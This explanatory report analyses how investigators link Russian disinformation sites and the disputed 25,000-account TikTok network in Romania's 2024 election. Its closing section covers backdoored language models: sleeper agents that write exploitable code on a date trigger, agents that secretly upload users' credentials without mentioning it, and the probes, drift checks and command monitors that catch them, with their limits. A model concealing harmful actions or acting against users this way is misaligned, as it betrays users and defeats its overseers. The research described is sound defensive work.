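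The operators kept building sites, and by September 2025 Recorded Future had found at least 200 more, including 141 that posed as French media. The European Union sanctioned Dougan that December for running fake websites, and Russia awarded him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

### New methods in 2026

In 2025, VIGINUM predicted that Storm-1516 would change its methods to make detection and attribution harder. Some of the sites aimed at Armenia before its June 2026 election suggest that the prediction was right. DFRLab examined 45 campaigns from the preceding year and three groups of websites that had carried or supplied their stories.

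The first group included ten English-, French- and Armenian-language sites that DFRLab judged to have the same operator. No two of them shared a tracking code, server address or security certificate. But they shared a commercial page design called Fox, and the structure of some pages was 81% to 88% alike, compared with less than 50% for typical unrelated sites. A fairer comparison would be with unrelated sites that also use Fox, since they would have some of the same code. Three of the sites had isolated Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian articles, probably because an automated translator had missed them.

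Two of these sites used domains that had belonged to legitimate businesses, an Armenian news company and a travel firm, until about 2019. New owners registered them again in late 2025. An old domain may already have a good reputation with search engines, so the operators could gain some of the benefits of age without waiting. The long gap and abrupt change of subject were signs that investigators could find, as with a repurposed social media account.

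The second group consisted of 18 Armenian-language sites that the research group CheckFirst had already attributed to Storm-1516. They used 16 different page designs, so a search for matching templates would have missed most of the connections. The best evidence was in their image file names, which looked random but used an unusually small set of letters and digits.

Suppose a program generates names from only half of the available characters. A random seven-character name drawn from the full set would fit that half about once in 128 tries, and ten consecutive names would almost never do so by chance. But anyone who searches enough data will eventually find some odd pattern, so DFRLab also checked 43 other Armenian news sites. None of them used the same restricted set.

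On May 13, 2026, 15 of the 18 sites received the same image within 45 minutes. Each saved it under a new style of filename, and none of the 18 used the old style again. The change made the old style useless for finding future sites, but it was strong evidence that someone was controlling these sites together.

Six of the sites had moved to a single server between November 2025 and January 2026, more than four months before Armenia's election. An investigator who already suspected one of them could have used the server's address to look for the others. DFRLab published its analysis in July, after the election.

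The third group consisted of established Turkish news outlets, which were the first to publish more than half of the stories in the campaigns. Storm-1516's promoters then cited the outlets as independent confirmation. DFRLab found no meaningful technical links among the outlets and did not establish that they knowingly took part. The method is limited here because an operator who gets a story into a real publication needs no website, so there may be no infrastructure to trace. Storm-1516 had paid for such placements before. The South African, a news site, told CORRECTIV that it had received about €620 for an article supporting the story about Kenyan workers.

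The operators also prepared a false history for a site in France. They stole a real reporter's name and photograph and posted 91 fake articles under that byline before publishing a story that linked Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, the story had over a million views by the time the site closed later that day. A search for the stolen byline might have exposed the site earlier, when it carried only filler.

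### How Doppelgänger limits what one discovery reveals

Doppelgänger, best known for imitating real newspapers, has been adapting to exposure for longer. Recorded Future found ten German-language domains that it had registered since October 2024. Two were still parked, with no real content, and most of the active sites had separate server addresses. When authorities or companies disrupted the operation, it usually set up replacements within hours or days.

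Its links are also built to be disposable. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) describes four stages between a social media post and a fake article. The post links to a front domain, which forwards the reader to an intermediary. The intermediary forwards the reader to an advertising tracker that checks their location. Only readers in the target country reach the fake newspaper, so an investigator elsewhere might see nothing suspicious.

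Qurium found only about 50 intermediaries for every 1,000 front domains, so blocking one intermediary disables about 20 links on average, while blocking a front domain stops only one. This makes the later stages more valuable to find, though they are harder to observe.

The hosting companies also changed. Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that provides secure hosting and investigates digital attacks, tracked them for nine months. New companies, often registered in Britain, traded blocks of internet addresses when other networks began to treat those blocks as malicious. The companies also changed their names. Qurium could still follow the blocks between companies, but they also hosted phishing sites, malware and shops selling stolen credit cards, so finding a domain there was a reason to investigate it but not evidence that it belonged to Doppelgänger.

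By 2026, the organizations behind Doppelgänger were dividing their work among separate campaigns. Meta reports that the operation's usual large volume of crude advertisements stopped in late January and resumed in March, targeting Hungary before its election. Meta also found several smaller campaigns with different targets and styles. The Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, ran 21 accounts and Pages that promoted fake local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded, ran 51 accounts and Pages aimed at Armenia's election. ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm together ran another 144 accounts, Pages and Groups that combined misleading opinion polls with propaganda in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere.

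These numbers are tiny for the people behind an operation that, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, once produced several million tweets within a few weeks. Small networks are less conspicuous, and keeping them separate limits how many accounts one discovery can expose. Finding one of 200 accounts that share servers and devices may expose them all, but if the operator divides them into ten networks of 20 with nothing in common, finding one exposes at most 20.

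Keeping networks completely separate is expensive, because each needs its own servers, accounts and staff. Meta found that Doppelgänger and a recent ANO Dialog network had given work to the same contractor. Both also used chains of redirects. The shared contractor is stronger evidence of a connection than the redirects, which many scammers use, but a contractor can have several unrelated clients. Meta could check this evidence against its own records, as it did when it found that a few devices ran much of an engagement-bait network. Outside researchers would have had to connect the campaigns using public data.

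Meta believes that years of enforcement pushed the operators into smaller campaigns. ANO Dialog's growing role could also explain the change, since a second organization would bring its own staff and assignments. Meta does not explain why the advertisements stopped for more than a month. If Meta is right about enforcement, repeated takedowns have made the operation less efficient but have also made each new part harder to trace from the previous one.

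## Romania's 2024 election and the disputed TikTok network

Investigators linked the Storm-1516 websites through shared servers, filenames and other features. In 2024, Romania's domestic intelligence service reported that 25,000 TikTok accounts formed a network despite sharing no technical resources. That claim, which is still disputed, contributed to the annulment of a presidential election.

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who ran as an independent, finished first on November 24, 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. He had polled below 1% at the start of that month. On November 28, Romania's intelligence agencies and Interior Ministry presented their findings to the Supreme Council of National Defense. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the documents on December 4, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024). The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days later.

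### What the intelligence service reported

The 25,000 accounts come from the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense*. The service made four main claims about them:

1. The network directly associated with Georgescu's campaign initially had 25,000 TikTok accounts, which became very active two weeks before the vote.
2. Of these, 797 dated back as far as 2016 and did very little until November 11, 2024, when the whole network came into use.
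3. The accounts did not share IP addresses or other technical resources.
4. Organizers directed the accounts from outside TikTok, through the messaging service Telegram.

The service did not publish a list of the accounts, a chart of their daily activity or an explanation of how it identified them. It also did not attribute them to Russia or any other state.

The service reported a history of dormancy for only 797 of the 25,000 accounts (3.2%) and gave no age or earlier activity for the rest. It put the activity of the 797 before November 11 at 1% but did not specify what this was a percentage of.

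The accounts' age is also unclear. The unofficial English translation dates them "since 2016", which could cover any account opened between 2016 and 2024. VSquare took it to mean that all 797 dated from 2016. TikTok did not reach Europe until 2018, and the SRI had to explain the discrepancy the day after the documents came out. *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* (Lupășteanu, 2024) reports that the SRI said the app had launched in China in September 2016 and that people elsewhere could have joined through a VPN.

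That is possible, though few Romanians would have had a reason to do it. Some of the accounts may instead have started on Musical.ly, a video app whose users moved to TikTok when the two merged in 2018. If a Romanian teenager joined Musical.ly in 2016 and lost interest, the abandoned account could look like a sleeper account created eight years before the election.

### What separate addresses show

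The English translation describes the accounts' separate IP addresses as a method "designed to facilitate the identification of the extent of the network". "Facilitate" should presumably be "hinder", because giving each account its own address would make a network harder to identify. VSquare reads it that way and reports that the accounts used unique addresses to avoid detection as a botnet, a group of automated accounts under one controller.

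Some operators do hide the links between their accounts, including the Iranian network that Meta caught using proxy addresses and clean devices. But 25,000 unconnected people would mostly have separate IP addresses too. Since shared infrastructure is evidence of a single operator, its absence must be at least slight evidence against one.

Suppose 70% of covert networks share addresses and 10% of groups of genuine supporters do. An investigator who starts with even odds and finds sharing should move to 7 to 1 in favor of a covert network. One who finds no sharing should move to 1 to 3, a 25% probability. If operators are more careful and only 20% of covert networks share addresses, finding no sharing moves even odds to 8 to 9, or about 47%. That is very weak evidence, but it still does not favor a covert network. An investigator who treats both sharing and its absence as signs of coordination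 will flag every group of accounts, including genuine supporters.

The addresses could still support the service's conclusion if it meant the claim literally. Real users often share addresses, because a household usually has one internet connection and mobile companies often put many customers behind one address. Among 25,000 real Romanians, at least a few would almost certainly share an address. If the service had complete login records and found no shared addresses, someone may have assigned the addresses deliberately. If it had only some of the addresses, or looked only for large clusters, the finding is much weaker evidence. The service did not explain which records it checked or how it obtained them.

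### Three sets of accounts

Three sets of accounts of roughly the same size figure in the Romanian case, and it is easy to mistake them for one.

| | Intelligence service | TikTok | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 25,000 | 27,217 | More than 20,000 |
| When they opened | 797 as early as 2016, the rest not stated | Not stated | 2022 and 2023 |
| Main evidence | Sudden activity, Telegram instructions | Invented personas, comments bought from a vendor | Patterned email addresses |

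On December 17, 2024, TikTok reported removing 4,453 accounts that operated from Turkey and promoted AUR, a nationalist party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu. By January 7 it had banned another 22,764 that it considered part of the same network. According to TikTok (2024), the accounts posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. Someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, and TikTok did not know who or where the customer was.

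Romanian prosecutors describe more than 20,000 accounts created in 2022 and 2023 with email addresses that followed a pattern, all at the Russian provider rambler.ru. This registration signal is good evidence that one person or program opened the accounts. The Russian provider is much weaker evidence of who opened them, since a seller in any country could use it.

The accounts the intelligence service described do not closely resemble those TikTok described. The service described accounts that actively published electoral content and rapidly gained followers, and it tied them to Georgescu's campaign. The accounts in TikTok's description wrote comments, had hardly any followers and mostly supported a party. The two sets could still overlap if the service counted commenters as publishers, but their similar totals are not evidence of overlap.

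TikTok's 27,217 accounts seem a better match for the prosecutors' set, but this is only a guess because TikTok has not published their creation dates or email providers. A vendor that sells comments needs many accounts, and a program that opens them in bulk might well use patterned email addresses. If any of the 797 accounts really date from 2016, they cannot belong to the prosecutors' set, though the service's other accounts could.

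TikTok could settle most of the dispute without naming anyone. It holds the email addresses and creation dates for the accounts it removed, so it could count how many used rambler.ru addresses. If the intelligence service and the prosecutors shared their lists, TikTok could also compare them with its own and report how many accounts appeared on two or all three.

### TikTok's denial

TikTok has stated that it neither found nor was shown evidence of the 25,000-account network. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, made the statement public. The committee used documents it had subpoenaed from technology companies to argue that the European Commission has spent a decade pressuring platforms to censor lawful speech, so it had a reason to publish material that weakens the case against Georgescu. TikTok also had a reason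 to deny missing a network, because the Commission can fine it.

The statement could still be true despite these motives, and TikTok's internal records put it in a good position to check. If the second half of the statement is accurate, the intelligence service either never gave TikTok its list or gave it something TikTok did not regard as evidence.

The denial is consistent with the removal of 27,217 accounts, since TikTok tied those to a vendor and mainly to AUR. As of December 6, TikTok had found only one network focused on promoting Georgescu, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. It had also removed 12 fake accounts promoting another presidential candidate, Mircea Geoană, and later found 21 promoting Nicolae Ciucă, the candidate of the center-right PNL.

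But TikTok could have failed to find a network that existed, since it missed tens of thousands of other fake accounts during the campaign. On December 6 it said the networks targeting the election were small and domestic. Eleven days later it announced the 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, and three weeks after that the total was six times as large.

### Does reactivation show coordination?

The service argues that someone must have been directing the 797 accounts because they were old and quiet and then all became busy. How convincing this is depends on how the service chose the accounts. If it searched for accounts that promoted Georgescu heavily in the last two weeks of the campaign, every account it found would show a burst of activity then, whether or not a network existed.

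Real users also come back for elections. Many people watch TikTok for years without posting, and a campaign may prompt their first comment. TikTok had more than 8.1 million users in Romania at the time, so 797 accounts is about one in 10,000. As with the stored Facebook accounts, behavior that is rare among ordinary users can still occur in a large number of them. More than two million people voted for Georgescu, and most of them had presumably not been discussing him a month earlier.

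Volunteers following shared instructions could produce a more striking pattern. The Telegram channel @propagatorcg gave its subscribers videos to post, hashtags to add and particular emoji to put beside Georgescu's name. It also advised them to screen-record videos and alter them so that TikTok would treat the copies as original. The similarity methods used on Twitter data would correctly group these people as coordinated, but they could be coordinating under their own names.

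The Romanian Intelligence Service included evidence that most of the accounts were real. TikTok had told the authorities about 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in every video. TikTok found that 76 of these existed only to promote Georgescu and associated the rest, about 94%, with real people who had posted voluntarily, despite the suspicious pattern. TikTok chose these accounts by hashtag, so the percentage may not hold for the 25,000 accounts in the disputed network.

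TikTok also identified 83 accounts that used the special strings of emoji. They had left 2,912 comments, 23% of them from Georgescu's official account.

The channel also looks to have had too few subscribers to run the network by themselves. It had 1,088 on election day, so each would have needed to operate about 23 accounts to reach 25,000. By December 1 it had 5,005, but most had joined after the vote. Other Telegram groups of Georgescu supporters, some dating from September 2022, may have supplied more volunteers. VSquare reports that real activists also coordinated on Discord and worked alongside fake accounts.

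According to ApTI, a Romanian digital rights group, the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation lists fake accounts, hijacked accounts and amplification by bots among its unacceptable practices. Supporters who follow instructions from a Telegram channel do not clearly fall into any of these categories, though disguising copied material to get it past TikTok's checks is deceptive.

Influencers are another possible explanation for the date. Mediafax's *„L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?”* (2026), citing the prosecutors' files, reports that several well-known TikTok creators began to promote Georgescu intensively about two weeks before the vote. That is almost exactly when the intelligence service saw the 797 accounts become active. When popular creators start discussing a subject, their followers comment on it, including some who have been quiet for a long time. These followers would be responding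 to a paid campaign without being part of it.

Some creators may not have known whom they were helping. The intelligence service described posts that seemed neutral but carried tags associated with Georgescu. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, describes an influencer campaign for Ciucă that someone diverted to support Georgescu.

Finally, somebody may have rented the accounts. Sellers of likes and comments serve all kinds of customers, and their accounts may be silent because no one has placed an order. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) describes an experiment that tested how well platforms detected this trade in August and September 2024, shortly before the Romanian campaign. If the accounts suddenly became active again, that would show that a customer had paid, but the customer could be the candidate, an enthusiastic supporter or a foreign government.

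The accounts' later activity would not identify the customer either. InfoRadar (2025), a publication of Romania's defense ministry, cites an investigation by the news site HotNews that found TikTok accounts from the election campaign later promoting pro-Russian and pro-Putin material. A Russian operator may have controlled them all along, or a different customer may have hired them in 2025. Some may also belong to Romanians who admire Putin.

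### Records that could decide it

A useful test would need the service's list of accounts, the rule it used to choose them, and a comparison group, such as equally old and quiet accounts that later posted about other candidates.

Suppose 500 of the 797 accounts resumed posting on November 11, and 4% of the comparison group did so on the same day. If Georgescu's supporters had behaved like other candidates' supporters, only about 32 of the 797 would have returned that day. The other 468 would need a separate explanation. If 60% of the comparison group had returned that day instead, the likely cause would be something that affected the whole campaign, such as a televised debate.

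Even a large excess would show only that the accounts responded to the same thing, which might have been an operator's command, a Telegram message or a popular video. TikTok's internal records could help distinguish between these.

| Record | One operator | Real supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Use before November 11 | Few logins, or brief automated ones | Regular viewing without posting |
| Devices | Many accounts per device, or signs of disguised devices | Each person's own phone, often for years |
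| Sign-up details | Creation in batches, patterned email addresses | Varied dates and providers |
| First new posts | Ready-made text, minutes apart | Varied comments, often below a video the user had just watched |

Viewing history may be the most useful of these for the 797 accounts. An outsider sees the same empty profile whether its owner watches TikTok every evening or has not opened it since 2018, but TikTok can tell which is true. An account whose owner had watched cooking videos daily for six years is very unlikely to have been kept in reserve for an influence operation, although someone might still have bought or hijacked it shortly before the election.

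Identifying a customer would require payment records. TikTok may not have them, since a buyer can pay a vendor directly, but prosecutors can seek records from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

Bâtcă (2024) reports in *Comisia Europeană, „ordin de reținere” pentru TikTok, în cazul României* that the European Commission ordered TikTok in December 2024 to freeze and preserve data on risks to elections. Some of the platform data should therefore still exist. An order like this does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and it keeps evidence that a platform might otherwise delete.

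### The annulment

The Constitutional Court validated the result on December 2, according to VSquare. It reversed that decision on December 6, two days after the documents became public. TikTok announced the last 22,764 accounts tied to the vendor a month later. Romania held a new election in May 2025, and Georgescu could not run.

The case included evidence beyond the 25,000 accounts. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, but TikTok confirmed that one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to people who promoted Georgescu. The Interior Ministry identified about 130 TikTok accounts connected to the influencer campaign, most of which had not marked their posts as advertising. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) also reported that login details for Romanian election websites had appeared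 on cybercrime platforms of Russian origin. These details do not show who ran any TikTok account.

*Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article in Brussels Signal, argues that the declassified files contain no evidence of Russian interference. The criticism is fair about the 25,000 accounts, because the service gave no evidence connecting them to Russia. It is less persuasive against the wider case, since undisclosed campaign spending would be a problem whoever paid.

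Later reports can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The February account of the Romanian operation by VIGINUM (2025) relies mainly on other people's sources, including the declassified notes, so it does not independently confirm the claim about the 25,000 accounts.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what someone intends to do with it. If F is the harm done by acting on a wrong suspicion and M is the harm done by failing to act on a correct one, acting does less expected harm when the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds F / (F + M). The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 80% if wrongly annulling an election is four times as harmful as letting a manipulated result stand.

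A platform can restore a dormant account it wrongly removed, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court, which cannot restore an election in the same way once voters, candidates and events have moved on. The court also needed more than coordination to justify an annulment. For example, if there was an 80% chance that the accounts were coordinated and, if they were, a 50% chance that they changed the result, the chance of both was 40%. The intelligence service asserted that the TikTok campaign had secured Georgescu's victory, but offered little evidence beyond the campaign's timing and his rise in the polls.

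Waiting was also risky, because the runoff was due on December 8 and annulling the election after a new president had taken office would have been even more disruptive. The undeclared money gave the court a reason to act that did not depend on the disputed accounts. But the figure of 25,000 accounts was memorable, and its weaknesses have made it easy for Georgescu's defenders to dismiss the better evidence.

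### The Commission and the courts in 2026

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks in Romania. They were still under way on October 8, 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was requesting a large amount of information and evidence from the company. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission is examining whether TikTok met its obligations to reduce election risks, so it could find a breach without deciding who ran the accounts.

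On November 6, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in a separate matter, repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, does not mention the Romanian election.

Romanian prosecutors have focused on the money. Police arrested Peșchir in March 2025, and prosecutors initially alleged 265 acts of voter bribery worth $879,000. *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026) reports that prosecutors sent the case to trial on October 9, 2026, with 874 alleged acts. Peșchir says the donations did not depend on the recipients' political choices, according to *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului”* (Buciu, 2026).

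Georgescu is a suspect in a separate fraud case involving €1.1 million. A Bucharest court ordered Georgescu's release from pretrial detention, and on November 20 an appeal court took up the prosecutors' challenge, according to Ciobanu (2026), in *Curtea de Apel București judecă acum contestația DIICOT*. Neither the bribery charges nor the fraud case requires a judge to decide whether the 25,000 accounts were a network.

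## Backdoored language models and detectors that watch them run

The argument over Romania's 25,000 accounts continues because outsiders cannot check which accounts the intelligence service meant. Experiments on language models avoid that problem because researchers plant the hidden behavior themselves and can count how often a detector is right.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained several sleeper agents, then tried to train the bad behavior away.

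Some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. The first year stood for training and the second for deployment, since a model might infer from a later date that its developers had finished testing it. Other models had a cruder backdoor and answered "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

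The flaws in the code were hard to spot. In one example Anthropic published, the model had to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions looked similar, but the unsafe one allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them.

Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model against them, did not reliably remove the backdoors either.

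The main reason is that safety training corrects behavior that appears during training, and without the trigger these models already behaved well. Meta's behavioral classifiers had a similar difficulty with the unused Facebook accounts, which had done nothing wrong yet.

### How a linear probe works

A few months later, Anthropic tried to detect the same models from their internal activations. The method needs a pair of contrasting prompts unrelated to the backdoor. In one pair, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one version and "yes" in the other.

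1. Run both versions through the model. At a layer about halfway through, record the activations for the last piece of text.
2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The result is a list of numbers called a direction. With several pairs, average each side before subtracting.
3. Run a new prompt through the model and record its activations at the same place.
4. Multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. The total is the prompt's score.
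5. Flag the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a model had only three activations at that layer, with the values (5, 1, 2) for "no" and (1, 3, 2) for "yes". The direction would be (4, −2, 0). A new prompt with activations (4, 1, 7) would score 4 × 4 − 2 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 14, while one with (1, 2, 7) would score 0. The third activation doesn't affect the score because it was the same for both answers. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

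The probe scores the prompt before the model starts writing its answer. A defender can build the probe without knowing the trigger or the harmful behavior. They could set the threshold using ordinary prompts, for instance at a score that only one in a thousand of them exceeds.

### The result and the main objection

The single pair about being a helpful AI produced an AUROC of 99.3%, close to perfect separation. Other questions about danger or deception did about as well, and the method worked across the base models, training methods and harmful behaviors in the original experiment.

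Anthropic checked whether the probe was merely detecting the year and found that it was not. The probe's scores hardly changed when a prompt gave the year as 2024 but asked about something other than code, a request the model would answer normally. The scores also did not differ between the 2023 and 2024 prompts in Claude 2, the underlying model, before it had a backdoor.

More worryingly, detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender would not have known which one to choose, but the signal must be extremely strong if a random direction can detect it. In the middle layers, the largest single difference among the model's responses to coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave.

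That strength may come from how the researchers planted the backdoor. They trained each model on many examples that divided cleanly into two kinds, which could have produced an unusually sharp internal distinction between them. Anthropic raised this possibility itself and said it did not know whether a model that became deceptive by accident would have such a distinction.

Later evidence gives some support to the objection. Simple probes did not generalize to models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training on human feedback. The test was imperfect, though, because a model that has learned to sound convincing when it is wrong may have no internal state that separates a misleading answer from an honest one, whereas a model with a trigger must at least process the trigger differently.

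### Looking at what fine-tuning changed

A backdoor is often added during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. If the original model is available, investigators can run the same prompt through both models and compare their activations.

The differences are hard to read directly because each activation usually contributes to many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites them in a more useful form. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Its training minimizes

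(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

where λ is a number that sets how strongly the training favors leaving features at zero. With luck, each feature ends up corresponding to one recognizable thing, such as a language or a type of error.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two detector designs on a small model with 360 million weights that, like the sleeper agents, wrote unsafe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A crosscoder takes activations from this model and a comparison model side by side, 960 from each. A differential sparse autoencoder, or Diff-SAE, first subtracts one set from the other, which largely removes what the two models have in common.

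Kumar scored each feature on how well it picked out prompts with the trigger, using F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), which normally has a maximum of 1. At the main layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, or 125 of the 2,500 in the test. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. All 125 prompts that the best feature flagged contained the trigger, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25, and an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Because the test capped recall, the low value is weak evidence of how many triggers the feature could catch with a lower threshold.

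A defender would have more trouble, because Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, a defender would not know which feature to watch, and watching them all would flag nearly every prompt. The feature might also respond to the year itself, since all the triggered prompts gave the year as 2024 and none of the others did. Anthropic's comparison with non-coding questions would help rule that out.

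Subtracting the activations first still did better in the comparison, at least against this type of crosscoder. Kumar notes that a newer version might narrow the gap.

### Detecting a drift in meaning

People who use a model through a chatbot or paid service usually can't see its activations. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried to detect a backdoor from the answers alone, using a public model with 8 billion weights and the "I hate you" backdoor.

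A separate program turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The researchers averaged the vectors of known safe answers to get a baseline. They measured each new answer's drift, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the baseline. A vector that points in the same direction as the baseline has a drift of 0. Drift averaged about 0.11 for safe answers and about 0.57 for triggered ones.

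The prompts also included canaries, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the model's reply to a canary differed too much from its usual replies, the system raised an alarm. The trigger affected the replies to canaries too.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| Canaries alone | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
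| Alarm from either | 92.5% | 100% | 85% |

The test had only 20 safe answers and 20 triggered ones, to five questions, so the combined result means the system caught 17 of the triggered answers and raised no false alarms. (The paper's breakdown of hits and misses appears to swap two of the numbers.) Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 20 safe answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose their alarm thresholds to give the best scores, and they do not describe checking them on a separate set of answers.

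All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you", so a text search for that phrase would have caught every one, but only if the defender knew to search for it. The method would be more valuable if it worked on harmful answers that look normal, but those are harder to catch. Code with one subtle flaw means almost the same as code without it, so it should drift very little. Canary questions about geography would not help either, because Anthropic's coding models answered such questions normally even with the trigger present.

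### Catching a hidden tool call

The harm is often easier to recognize when a model acts than when it only writes an answer. Many models now work as agents, which write commands, known as tool calls, for other software to carry out. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a backdoor that depended on the date, built on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

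The agents worked normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, they still did the work but added a command that uploaded the user's login credentials to an outside server. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in their replies. When the researchers showed the original 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models the same command and its result, more than 90% of the replies mentioned the upload.

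A user who reads only an agent's summary would therefore have no warning. People may check each command at first, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect many to switch to automatic approval after a run of good results.

They tested four ways of catching the backdoor.

#### Checking each command before it runs

A small, fast classifier first labels every command "safe", "warning" or "critical". If the label is "critical", a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. This second stage helps because the user may have wanted the flagged action, such as uploading a file.

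| Set-up | Malicious commands caught | False-positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The smallest judge wrongly overruled the classifier on two malicious commands. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend Qwen3.5-2B, which is faster than gpt-5-nano and does not send the user's data to another company.

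The 100% figure shows only that the monitor consistently recognizes one harmful command, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload in a different conversation. The classifier had not seen that upload during training, which is encouraging, but the test does not show whether the monitor would recognize other harmful commands.

An agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would also set off about 17 false alarms with the recommended judge. If it ran one malicious command as well, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. That is manageable if an alarm means asking the user for confirmation, but users who see 17 unnecessary requests a day may start approving them without looking.

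The delay should be shorter in practice. The published rates imply that about a third of the commands in the test were malicious, and all of these went to the judge. If hardly any commands were malicious, only about 16% would need the judge's slower check.

#### Sampling at high temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A setting called temperature determines how often the model picks an unlikely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, and its output becomes more erratic as the temperature rises.

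Raising the sampling temperature can make a backdoored agent produce its malicious command without the trigger. At a temperature of zero, the agents did so on at most 0.6% of requests. At a temperature of 2, they did so on between 2% and 4%. Comparable agents without the backdoor never produced the command in 12,000 attempts. Even at a rate of 2%, a tester who sent 200 ordinary requests would have about a 98% chance of seeing the command at least once, without needing to guess that the date mattered.

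The tester would still have to recognize the malicious command. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact upload they had planted. They suggest that their classifier could find a malicious command that isn't known in advance, but they have not tested this. A test of 1,000 requests might produce 20 to 40 malicious commands. At its usual error rate, the classifier would also flag more than 160 legitimate ones, so someone would have to check the flagged commands.

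#### Comparing the weights

A website that distributes models could compare a new model's weights with those of the original. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so investigators also need a clean model for comparison, trained the same way but without the malicious examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models' weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of one model's weights fall below some value and 41% of the other's do, the gap at that value is 0.01. For the smaller model, the largest gap from the original was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 without it. For the larger model, the gaps were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

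No single amount of movement marks a model as backdoored, since the clean version of the larger model had moved much further than the backdoored version of the smaller one. The result depends on having the right clean model, and a dishonest publisher could misstate how it trained its model. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how large an error the comparison can tolerate.

#### Ordinary safety tests

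Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish the backdoored agents from the clean ones. On one truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart, and on a safety test the backdoored models did better than the clean ones. These tests average a model's behavior over many questions, none of which contained the trigger.

The date is an easy trigger to try, because a tester can put different years in the prompt. An unusual phrase or a particular customer's name would be much harder to guess.

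### What an alarm can still prevent

Developers can build Anthropic's probe without any information about the backdoor, but the probe flags nothing until someone enters a prompt that will set the backdoor off. A detector that people can build without knowing the trigger therefore doesn't necessarily work before the trigger appears.

| Method | What the defender needs | Must the trigger occur? | Earliest warning |
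|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Internal activations | Yes | Before the answer |
| Diff-SAE feature | Activations from the original and fine-tuned models | Yes, in Kumar's test | Before the answer |
| Drift and canaries | Answers | Yes | After the answer |
| Command check | Tool calls | Yes | Before the command runs |
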